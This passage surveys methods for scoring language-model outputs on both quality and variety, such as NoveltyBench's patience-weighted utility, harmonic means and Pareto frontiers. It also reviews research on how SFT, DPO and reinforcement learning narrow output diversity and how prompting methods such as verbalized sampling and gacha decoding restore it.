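An evaluator who wants to name a winner has to decide how many extra jokes make up for a loss of four points in quality. Every combined score contains an answer to that question, even if the formula hides it. Researchers usually do one of the following:

- count only the different answers that reach a minimum score
- add up the scores but give repeats nothing
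- multiply quality by variety or novelty, or take their harmonic mean
- plot quality against variety and leave the decision to the reader

### Counting different answers above a bar

The simplest method is to set a bar (a minimum score), throw out every answer below it and count the different answers that remain.

| Minimum score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |

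Whether model B wins, ties or loses depends on where the bar is set. The method assumes that a joke just below the bar is useless to the user, and that a joke rated 8 is worth no more than one that barely passes. This is reasonable for computer programs, which either run or crash, but not for jokes, which can be more or less funny.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call their version of this idea effective semantic diversity, meaning diversity among outputs that meet a quality threshold. They developed it mainly on programs, using 108 tasks that describe the input but leave open what the program should compute. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a result each time. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same results on every test. For $K$ answers to one prompt,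 the first form of the measure is

$$\text{Div}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{\text{number of different meanings among the valid answers}}{K}$$

With a bar of 5 as the test of validity, Models A and B both score 2/5.

Dividing by $K$ makes scores hard to compare across sample sizes. A model that tells two good jokes equally often scores 0.2 with ten answers and 0.02 with a hundred, though its behavior is the same. Shypula and colleagues therefore add a pairwise form, which averages over all pairs of answers. For this model, the share of pairs with two different jokes is about 0.56 with ten answers and 0.51 with a hundred, and it approaches 0.5 as the sample grows.

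Anyone who reuses the pairwise form should check which rule they are copying. The equation in the main text gives a pair 0 if both answers are invalid, or if both are valid and mean the same thing. Every other pair gets 1, including pairs with one valid and one invalid answer. With a bar of 5, Model B has two valid jokes and three invalid ones. Six of its ten pairs are mixed and one contains two valid jokes with different meanings, so it scores 0.70. Model A scores 0.40.

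An appendix states the rule differently, giving 0 to any pair in which *either* answer is invalid. Model B's score then drops to 0.10, while Model A's stays at 0.40. The appendix version fits the stated aim of measuring diversity among good outputs, so the equation in the main text is probably a mistake. A model that wrote five identical working programs and five broken ones would score 0.56 under the main-text rule and 0 under the appendix rule.

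The appendix has a similar slip. Its formula for prose applies the quality cutoff of 0.5 to only one answer in each pair. It would be more sensible to require both answers to pass.

### NoveltyBench: giving repeats no credit

NoveltyBench has no bar. Every new answer earns its quality score, and every repeat earns nothing.

Zhang and colleagues assembled 1,100 prompts. They wrote 100 themselves, covering random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), factual questions with many correct answers (a capital city in Africa), creative writing, and matters of opinion such as the best car to buy. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected requests that allow varied answers, and its choices matched the researchers' labels 85% of the time on a sample of 100.

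Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names is therefore a repeat. This definition is closer to what users care about than a distance between embeddings, but somebody has to apply it. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. It agreed with their labels on 79% of the test pairs. (An appendix gives the accuracy as 71%, so one of the figures may be a slip.)

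To group a model's answers, the program takes them in order and compares each with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. Errors can build up, because an answer that differs from five existing groups must be judged different all five times to count as new. If each comparison were right 79% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of that would be only 31%. The real errors can't be that damaging, since one model averaged 6.74 groups in ten answers, but the counts for varied models could still be too low.

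The benchmark then models a user who reads answers one at a time. After each answer, the user asks for another with probability $p$, called patience, and otherwise stops. Zhang and colleagues borrowed this idea from research on search engines, where people are less likely to see results further down the page. With $k$ answers, the score is

$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i\, u_i\, p^{\,i-1}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{\,k-1}}$$

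where $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it is a repeat. The denominator makes the weights add up to 1, so a model that always gave new, perfect answers would score 10.

The benchmark sets patience to 0.8 and draws ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1. The first answer then has a weight of 0.224, the second 0.179 and the tenth 0.030. A model that gave one perfect answer and repeated it nine times would score 2.24, which is a useful figure to compare with the results for these models from 2024 and early 2025:

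| Model | Different answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama-3.2-1B would rank first of the 20 models tested on variety alone, but its utility was below GPT-4o's because so many of its answers were poor. Gemma-2-2B's answers were slightly less varied, and it had the highest utility. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than a model with one perfect answer, which a ranking by quality alone would not have shown.

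The online leaderboard of NoveltyBench lists the same utilities, but every count of different answers is exactly 1.00 higher, so Llama-3.2-1B has 7.74. The constant gap looks like a difference in counting, such as numbering the groups from zero. It doesn't affect the order of the models, but anyone comparing a new model with the old ones needs to know which convention their software uses.

### What patience assumes about the user

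Whether Model A or Model B scores higher depends on the patience value. Only Model A's first and fourth jokes are new, so at a patience of 0.8 its utility is (8 + 0.512 × 8)/3.36, or 3.60. Model B's five jokes are all new, which gives it a utility of 4.05.

| Patience | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.65 | 4.19 |
| 0.8 | 3.60 | 4.05 |
| Approaching 1 | 3.20 | 4.00 |

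At patience 0, the user reads one joke and leaves, so the score is the quality of the first answer, as in an ordinary benchmark. The models tie at a patience of about 0.63. Similarly, among the real Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the larger ones did better at patience 0, but their utility fell faster as patience rose. Whether a larger model is more useful therefore depends partly on the patience value the evaluator chose.

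The score also depends on the order of the answers, which is partly luck. Model A happened to tell its second joke in its fourth answer. If it had told that joke in its second answer, its utility at patience 0.8 would have been 4.28, enough to beat Model B. Averaged over every possible order of the same jokes, the scores are 3.88 for Model A and 4.00 for Model B, and the patience at which they tie moves to about 0.77. Most of Model B's apparent lead was therefore due to the order. This luck largely cancels out over 1,100 prompts, but a small evaluation should average over orders.

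Other assumptions are harder to fix by averaging. The chance of continuing is the same whether the last joke was good, bad or a repeat. A real user might stop after a good joke because they are satisfied, or give up after a repeat. The formula also gives credit only to the first version of each answer. If a model tells the mugging joke badly and then tells it well, the second version gets no credit.

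More importantly, the score adds the values together, so five mediocre jokes can be worth more than one good one. That makes sense for someone who enjoys each new joke or is collecting ideas, but less sense for someone who needs one joke for a speech. That person will keep the best joke they see, and none of Model B's jokes scores as high as Model A's 8, however many they read. For this user, an evaluator should instead report the average best score among the first few answers.

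### Products and harmonic means

Multiplying quality by variety removes the need for a bar or a patience setting. For prose, Shypula and colleagues score each pair of answers as

$$V(g_1) \times V(g_2) \times \left(1 - \text{Sim}(g_1, g_2)\right)$$

where $V$ is quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\text{Sim}$ is similarity on the same scale. They average this over pairs. Suppose quality is the joke's score divided by 10, and similarity is 1 for the same joke and 0 for different ones. Model A then scores 0.26 and Model B 0.16, the opposite of the result from NoveltyBench's formula at its usual patience. Quality enters the product twice, so halving the quality of every answer cuts the score to a quarter. This suits a user who needs two good alternatives at once, but it is a heavy penalty for a user who reads one answer at a time.

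The two parts of the product also overlap. GPT-4.1-mini scored both quality and similarity, and one of its six quality criteria for stories was originality, which included avoiding clichés. A story with a stock plot could therefore lose marks for quality and again for resembling the evaluated model's other stories.

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, use a harmonic mean and apply it to novelty instead of diversity. They later published the work at a 2026 conference as *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*. For each output, they calculate

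$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2qo}{q+o}$$

where $q$ is quality from 0 to 1 and $o$ is originality, the fraction of the output's $n$-grams that don't appear in the model's training data. (What they call novelty therefore includes quality.) A harmonic mean is never more than twice its smaller part. If the mugging joke has a quality of 0.8 and appears word for word in the training data, its score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.4. A joke with 0.5 on both parts scores 0.5, well above the 0.32 of a joke with a quality of 0.8 and an originality of 0.2. The formula assumes that great polish can't make up for copying, and that fresh wording can't make up for nonsense.

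The measure was tested on story endings, single lines of poetry and practical problems to solve with everyday objects. GPT-4o scored quality from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.53, 0.61 and 0.62 on the three tasks, respectively. Raising the temperature of the base model OLMo-7B first increased the harmonic mean of originality and quality, because the wording became more original, then reduced it as quality fell sharply, even though originality kept rising. The combined score therefore penalizes poor text that would inflate n-gram novelty, at least when quality drops enough for the judge to detect it.

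As with other n-gram scores, the result depends on the length of the runs. Human-written solutions to the practical problems scored 0.51 with four-word runs and 0.86 with six-word runs when compared against the same training data.

The order of combining and averaging also matters. On poetry, OLMo-7B had an average quality of 0.39 and an average originality of 0.41, measured with five-word runs. The harmonic mean of those two averages is 0.40, but the average of the individual harmonic means was only 0.26, so many lines must have scored much higher on one part than on the other. A model whose output is half well-written clichés and half original gibberish can have respectable averages without ever writing a line that is both good and original, so Padmakumar and colleagues are right to combine the parts before averaging.

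Because the measure is calculated for one output at a time, it can't detect repetition. An evaluator could instead take the harmonic mean of a whole set's average quality and the share of its answers that are different. Model A's values of 0.8 and 0.4 give a score of 0.53, and Model B's values of 0.4 and 1 give 0.57.

Even this narrow win depends on how the evaluator converts scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The figures above come from dividing by 10. If the judge's lowest possible score is 1, subtracting 1 and dividing by 9 is just as reasonable. Model A still scores 0.53, but Model B drops to 0.50 and loses. This choice is easy to overlook because a product or harmonic mean has no visible setting like a bar or patience.

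### Reporting the frontier

An evaluator can avoid setting an exchange rate between quality and variety by plotting them on separate axes. One result *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of results that no other result dominates. Models A and B are both on the frontier because each scores higher than the other on one axis. A third model with two different jokes and an average quality of 6 would be off the frontier because Model A dominates it.

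One point per model on a plot of quality against variety is rarely enough, because changing the temperature can move the point. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* therefore plotted NoveltyBench's count of different answers against its reward score at several temperatures. At two model sizes, the curve for the paper's training method lay beyond the curves for the original model and for ordinary reinforcement learning. When one curve is better throughout, the same method wins under any sensible weighting of quality against variety.

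Curves often cross, however. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) compares diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps. Duo did best when the researchers matched the variety of natural text, measured by entropy, and CANDI did best when they matched its predictability. A single score would have put one model first and hidden the other's advantage.

Readers still want a single number, so researchers summarize the curves, which requires the choices that plotting them avoided. A common summary is the area between a curve and a reference point that stands for the worst acceptable result. *APEX* (2026), which applies the method to image generation, notes that the reference point changes what the area means. It can also change which model scores higher. Measured from zero on both axes, Model A covers an area of 2 × 8 = 16 and Model B covers 5 × 4 = 20. Measured from one joke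 and a quality of 3, the areas are 1 × 5 = 5 and 4 × 1 = 4, so Model A scores higher.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* tests BACo, a method that switches between a base model and its assistant version while generating text. The paper compares methods using two scores taken from plots of quality against diversity. Coverage is the area under a method's curve, and Dominance is the share of the overall frontier that the method contributes. Both are averaged over 22 plots, one for each pairing of 11 diversity measures with two quality measures. BACo had higher Coverage than the assistant alone (0.403 against 0.186), but the assistant had higher Dominance (39.0% against 32.7%).

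The researchers explain that high temperatures made the assistant write long, poor text, which inflated the word-based diversity measures. BACo led on both summaries when diversity was measured by meaning. The inflation is a good reason to prefer measures of meaning, but it also shows how much an average over 22 plots depends on which plots are included.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes how to put such curves on a common scale. The quality axis runs from the base model's quality at a temperature of 1 to the assistant's quality at the same temperature, and points outside that range don't count. This rule keeps gibberish out of the summary, but taken literally, it also excludes any setting that produces better answers than the assistant does at a temperature of 1.

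### The reward model's own preferences

All of these methods need a quality score for every answer. NoveltyBench gets its scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and converts the raw rewards to a scale from 1 to 10 by matching them to GPT-4's scores for 2,400 other answers. A "quality" of 7 therefore depends on how two models score answers, and users may judge the same answer differently.

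When two models' scores are close, a small bias in the reward model can change which one ranks higher. Suppose the reward model takes one point off each of Model B's jokes because they are unfamiliar, but doesn't penalize Model A's well-known jokes. Model B's utility at patience 0.8 falls from 4.05 to 3.05, below Model A's 3.60. The score would still appear to reward variety, but a model could do well on it only if its varied outputs were also familiar.

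The evaluation of BACo suggests that such errors occur in practice. On a set of NoveltyBench prompts, the reward model gave the assistant's answers and BACo's similar scores, 5.93 and 5.85. Four expert annotators rated the quality of the assistant's answers at 2.83 out of 5 and BACo's at 4.04. Repetition may have made the assistant's answers seem worse to the annotators than each would have seemed alone. Even so, an evaluator who relied on the reward model would have concluded that BACo increased variety but slightly reduced quality, when the annotators thought its quality was much better.

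Style may also skew comparisons with human writers. Eight of the NoveltyBench researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written, as a baseline for three models. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro for a different answer, with the earlier answers still in the context, both models exceeded the human utility score. The researchers attribute this to the models' added diversity. But the people often answered in a word or two, such as "Greg" as a name for a horse or "Prius" as the best car, while the models explained their suggestions in full sentences. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with explanations, some of the models' advantage comes from style.

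Some quality scores penalize unusual answers by design. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) plots a frontier in which quality is the average log-probability that the language model gives to its own text. An improbable answer therefore scores badly even if readers think it is good. Sampling less probable text must lower this score, so part of the trade-off on the plot follows from the definition of quality. One of the two quality measures for BACo has a similar problem, because it scores text by how predictable it is to the assistant. These scores can help detect broken text, but they shouldn't be the only measure of quality in a study of originality.

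The evaluator should check the scores against human ratings, as with any model judge, using a sample that includes both common and unusual answers. Recalculating the combined score with a second reward model takes less work than collecting human ratings, but the two reward models may share a bias.

### Reporting the parts and the settings

A combined score can rise because of higher quality or higher originality. Between the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, the harmonic mean for story endings rose because quality increased from 0.61 to 0.77, while originality measured on five-word runs barely changed (0.376 and 0.374). The later version of the work reports that moving from OLMo-7B to the newer OLMo-2 7B raised the score through originality. Someone choosing a model for its fresh wording would care only about the second improvement.

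An evaluator should report the average quality, the number of different answers and the share of answers above the quality threshold alongside any combined score. The evaluator should also report the number of answers per prompt, the temperature and the rule for grouping answers, because each can change the result.

The evaluator should also choose the bar and patience before seeing the results, based on the intended use. If a joke service's records show that 30% of users ask for another joke each time, patience should be about 0.3, and Model A wins by 5.77 to 4.39. To set the bar, the evaluator could have people mark a sample of answers as usable or not, then pick the score that best separates the two groups.

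Then the evaluator should vary both settings and report where the winner changes. In the joke comparison, Model B's utility, averaged over orders, is higher only when patience is above about 0.77. Model B offers more usable jokes only if a joke that scores 4 counts as usable.

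## How preference tuning changes quality and variety

Early studies of tuned models measured variety but not whether the outputs lost to tuning were any good. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarize text. According to Shypula and colleagues, the models trained with reinforcement learning wrote summaries that varied less in both wording and meaning than those from models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) notes that Kirk's team found no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. In 2025, Peter West and Christopher Potts stated a broader conclusion in their title, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*.

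Less variety is a loss only if the missing outputs were worth having. A base model asked for a coffee joke may give an opinion about decaf instead. If tuning stops it from doing that, its outputs become less varied and more useful.

### More usable answers, more repeats among them

Shypula and colleagues tested this with effective semantic diversity, which counts variety only among outputs that are good enough. They compared base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on 108 programming tasks and 100 story prompts. The table shows, in standard deviations, how preference-tuned models differed from SFT models.

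| | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Diversity, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |

The second row matches the early finding, while the third reverses it. Among programs that ran, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models. They still scored higher in the third row because many more of their programs ran.

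When a model is scored by the share of answer pairs that contain two different usable answers, quality counts more than variety. Let $v$ be the share of usable answers and $\delta$ the chance that two usable answers differ. The score is then about $v^2\delta$. Suppose 30% of a base model's jokes are usable and two usable ones differ 90% of the time. Its score is 0.3² × 0.9, or about 0.08. If 90% of a tuned model's jokes are usable but two usable ones differ only 40% of the time, its score is 0.9² × 0.4, or about 0.32, four times as high.

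Someone who can easily filter jokes might still prefer the base model. It takes about thirty jokes to produce nine usable ones, while the tuned model takes ten, but the base model's nine repeat one another much less. So the result holds when the number of outputs is fixed, as it is for most people using a chatbot, but not for someone who can generate hundreds and discard most of them.

The evidence is also stronger for some methods and tasks than for others. On programs, reinforcement learning clearly beat SFT, but DPO's small advantage over SFT could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.27). On stories, model-judged quality counts twice in the score, so better prose could raise the score without any new plots. The researchers tested for duplicates among good outputs only on programs.

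### Where the Olmo 3 models lost their variety

Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras followed variety through each stage of training in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, published in April 2026. They studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after every stage. The versions belong to three lines, all from the same base model:

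- **Think** models reason in writing before they answer. For SFT, the developers used about 2.3 million answers from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think SFT model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- **RL-Zero** models skip SFT and DPO and go straight to reinforcement learning.

Each model gave 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and questions about values. The researchers measured diversity as the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

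| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all of the loss of variety happened during SFT. In the Instruct line, DPO also removed a lot of variety. A plausible explanation is that training on two teachers' answers narrows a model early, and that broader examples leave more variety for DPO to remove.

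The Instruct figure of −38 is the net result of two rounds of SFT. That model began as the Think SFT model, whose diversity had already fallen by 62%, and the second round, on broader data, restored some of it. The two lines also differ in several ways, so the study can't show that the number of teachers caused the difference. Both lines still finished with about a third of the base model's diversity.

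RL-Zero kept most of its variety but was much less reliable than the final Think and Instruct models. Its versions answered 50% to 61% of primary-school maths problems correctly on the first try, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

The losses were mostly in meaning. On stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Shypula and colleagues also found more varied wording in stories after preference tuning. An evaluator who counted only word sequences would have concluded that tuning made the stories more diverse. (As the Hivemind dispute showed, embeddings respond to style as well as ideas, so the fall in distance isn't a pure count of lost plots.)

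The researchers also made the Think models answer without written reasoning, to test whether the reasoning caused the loss of diversity. They conclude that removing it never restores diversity, which is roughly true for most tasks but not for summaries. On Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. Summaries of news articles also became more varied, but a model judge preferred them much less often, so some of the recovered variety probably came from bad summaries.

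### Wrong answers removed and right answers lost

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of errors from narrowing among correct answers. They measured diversity twice, first over all 16 answers ($D_a$) and then over the correct ones ($D_c$). The share of the fall that remains after excluding errors is

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

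Suppose diversity over all answers falls by 0.25, from 0.40 to 0.15, and diversity over correct answers falls by 0.15, from 0.25 to 0.10. Then 60% of the overall fall (0.15/0.25) comes from narrowing among correct answers. The other 40% comes from the loss of varied mistakes, which should not count as a harm.

| Task | Share due to narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions, such as a word limit | 83% |
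| Maths | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Harder Python programs (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The loss of diversity can therefore be harmful on some tasks and quality control on others. The exact shares are less certain. $D_c$ is defined only for prompts where the model gives at least two correct answers, so the base model's figure may leave out the hardest prompts. For code, the result also depends on the measure. The Think model's correct HumanEval answers showed little narrowing when measured with embeddings, but they were quite similar to one another in program structure.

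Variety among correct answers is useful when people ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. On algebra problems, RL-Zero-Math and the Think model without reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the most common answer raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. This doesn't prove that variety caused the larger gain, since the two models may also make different kinds of mistakes.

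### Better stories of fewer kinds

Stories have no correct answers, so the researchers couldn't split the loss in the same way. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different stories in a set, was 6.9 for 16 stories from the base model and about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. Yet GPT-4.1-mini preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, and its stories were preferred to the base model's about half the time.

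Most of this narrowing happened before preference tuning began. The published distances imply that SFT removed 56% of the base model's story diversity in the Think line and 49% in the Instruct line. DPO removed only another 6% and 9%, respectively.

Comparing stories two at a time can't detect repetition, but the 97% does suggest that many of the base model's stories were poor. If every tuned story is usable, more than about 38% of the base model's kinds of story (2.6/6.9) must be usable for it to offer more usable kinds than the tuned model. Nobody measured that share for these models. Measuring it with human readers would be worthwhile, because Karouzos and colleagues treat the model judge's verdicts on creative writing as background rather than primary evidence.

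Diversity fell even more on questions about values, dropping by 78% in both lines on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics. An embedding distance can't show which opinions disappeared or whether the remaining answers present several sides.

### When a tuned model is too varied

"Too little variety" needs a target. For a model that stands in for survey respondents, the right amount is whatever the real population shows. In their September 2026 study, Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people by asking how often two independent answers match. If outcome $a$ has probability $\pi(a)$, the chance of a match is

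$$C(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)^2$$

They then divided the model's value by the human value. Suppose people tell four coffee jokes equally often, so two people tell the same joke 25% of the time. If a model tells one of those jokes 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, two of its responses match 52% of the time, for a ratio of 2.1. If a model tells ten jokes equally often, two of its responses match 10% of the time, for a ratio of 0.4, so it is more varied than the people it is supposed to imitate.

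In tests of four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families, three were too repetitive on three opinion surveys, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, both Gemma models were too repetitive, but both Qwen models were too varied. The lowest median ratio was 0.74.

This is a counterexample to the idea that tuning always leaves a model too repetitive. It is weaker evidence that the Qwen models had a wider range of good solutions, because the human programs had all passed an online judge's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the extra variety may have come from incorrect programs.

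Further SFT on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. One Qwen model that started near 1 reached a ratio of 2.2 on the General Social Survey before falling back towards 1.

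The researchers also prove a limit on the mismatch:

$$|C(\text{human}) - C(\text{model})| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{model})}$$

A model that reproduces the human distribution closely enough must have nearly the right variety, but even a small divergence allows a large difference. With a divergence of 0.01 and a human match rate of 25%, the model's match rate could be anywhere from 15% to 35%.

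### How typicality bias could narrow a model

If SFT can restore variety, why does post-training usually reduce it? Zhang and colleagues, who introduced verbalized sampling, put much of the blame on typicality bias in the ratings. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and they write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

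Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference tuning, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The log-probability is a proxy for familiarity, because a model trained on a lot of text gives typical text a high probability. The last term depends only on the prompt.

For the usual objective, reward minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty, the best possible model is

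$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting the biased reward turns the familiarity term into $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$, which is the same as $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha/\beta}$. The prompt-only term cancels because it affects every answer equally. This leaves

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

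Suppose two jokes are equally good and the original model tells them 60% and 40% of the time. If $\alpha = \beta$, the power is 2. Squaring gives 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. The bias acts as a tiebreaker between equally good answers, so it has more influence when a prompt has many of them.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.57 when familiarity was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another, and neither value is plausibly due to chance. Under a Bradley–Terry model, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 means that an answer with perplexity lower by a factor of 2.7 has about 1.8 times the odds of winning.

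Putting 0.57 straight into the formula would exaggerate the effect, because the researchers fitted it to the average log-probability *per token*, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, using 0.57 directly gives a power of 6.7 and turns the 60–40 split into 94–6. If both jokes are 20 tokens long, the weight on the whole log-probability is only 0.57/20, so the power is about 1.3 and the split becomes 63–37. Even this is only a rough guide, because $\beta$ has to be on the same scale as the reward.

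Equal correctness is also a weak control for quality, because a predictable answer may be clearer or better organized than an odd one, and people may reasonably find it more helpful. Most of HelpSteer isn't jokes or stories. The fitted weight is good evidence that raters favor typical text, but it doesn't show how much of that preference is a mistake or how strong it is for creative work.

### Data and algorithm explanations

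Typicality bias is one of several explanations for the loss of variety. Another is that the example answers in SFT cause it. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared base and instruction-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters on short stories. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. In the researchers' own training runs, models that fitted the SFT data better or saw more examples had less variety.

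This seems to contradict Skobelev and colleagues, who found that more examples improved variety. The two results are compatible if SFT copies the range of its data. More examples would then make a model narrower if they came from a narrow source, but bring it closer to the population if they came from a varied one. The recovery of the Olmo Instruct model is also consistent with this.

Other researchers blame the training method. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the KL penalty only softens the pull towards the highest-scoring answer. If two answers are equally likely before training, the one with the higher reward becomes $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$ times as likely as the other, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With a gap of 0.1, it becomes 2.7 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 148 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.02.

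An experiment in the same paper separates this explanation from rater bias. The researchers asked a Llama model for random personas, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. A simple rule gave every correctly formatted persona a reward of 1 and every other output a 0, so no human rater could favor a familiar name. The original model named more than 10% of its personas Astrid, and ordinary DPO made the personas even less varied. This shows that tuning can reduce variety without typicality bias in the reward, though the bias may still matter when people do the rating.

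| Explanation | Main evidence | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer typical text | A positive weight in 6,874 matched pairs | Losses at SFT, which uses no preference pairs |
| SFT examples are too narrow | The Think line's 62% loss, and less variety with more examples | Losses at later stages |
| Training concentrates on whatever scores well | Less varied personas under a rule-based reward | Why RL-Zero kept 93% of its diversity |

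All three explanations could apply to the same model. For stories from the Olmo models, the SFT explanation looks strongest, because most of the loss occurred at that stage. Nik Khah and Bahreini's two small model families also lost most of their unpredictability at SFT. But raters' tastes may have entered the SFT data indirectly, if a preference-tuned teacher model wrote the example answers.

### Asking for several answers at once

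*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) suggests that tuned models can produce a much wider range of text than they normally do. The study collected 1.1 million poems from 16 tuned models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and one model family opened 17% of its poems with "in twilight's hush". But each model also found rhymes for at least 3,700 different words. The study included no base models, so it can't show that tuning caused the repetition.

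Verbalized sampling is an attempt to reach that range with a different prompt, such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The reasoning is that a request for one joke produces the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution should produce a typical spread of jokes.

Zhang and colleagues had people compare pairs of outputs for diversity on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

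| | One at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced 93% of the improvement, and the remaining 0.08 could easily be noise. Adding probabilities seemed to help more with poems and stories. The paper's headline 25.7% gain in "human evaluation scores" matches the poem ratings in the table, but those are ratings of diversity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not people, rated quality, and the scores it gave fell somewhat for both kinds of list, though less so with larger models.

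Verbalized sampling did less well in a later comparison, *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its joint score measured diversity only among answers whose quality was at least 95% of the model's usual average for that prompt. Plain lists often beat every existing method tested, including verbalized sampling.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference. They tuned the number of answers per list, and they collected up to 512 answers per prompt, whereas Zhang and colleagues collected 30 in lists of five. Someone who wants only a few poems could therefore still benefit from asking for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also got their most varied sets by asking for all the answers in one prompt.

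Lists work because the model can see its earlier answers and avoid them. They work less well for long stories, since only a few fit into one response before quality drops, and a second list may repeat the first. Gacha decoding, the method that Geng and colleagues propose, gets around this by listing decisions instead of finished answers:

1. The model names the choices that will shape the story, such as the setting and the narrator.
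2. It lists several options for the first choice.
3. A random number generator picks one.
4. The model lists options for the next choice, given the earlier picks, and the process repeats.
5. The model combines the picks into a plan and writes the story.

With Opus 4.8 on open-ended chat requests, about 55 answers from this method were as varied as 256 from plain lists, and about 12 were as varied as 256 from verbalized sampling. When the model, instead of a random number generator, chose from its lists, the diversity score fell from 10.6 to 5.3 because the model kept picking options near the middle.

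These are large gains on a score that excludes poor answers, but language models judged the quality. If the judging models missed a forced or awkward premise, the method would get credit for it.

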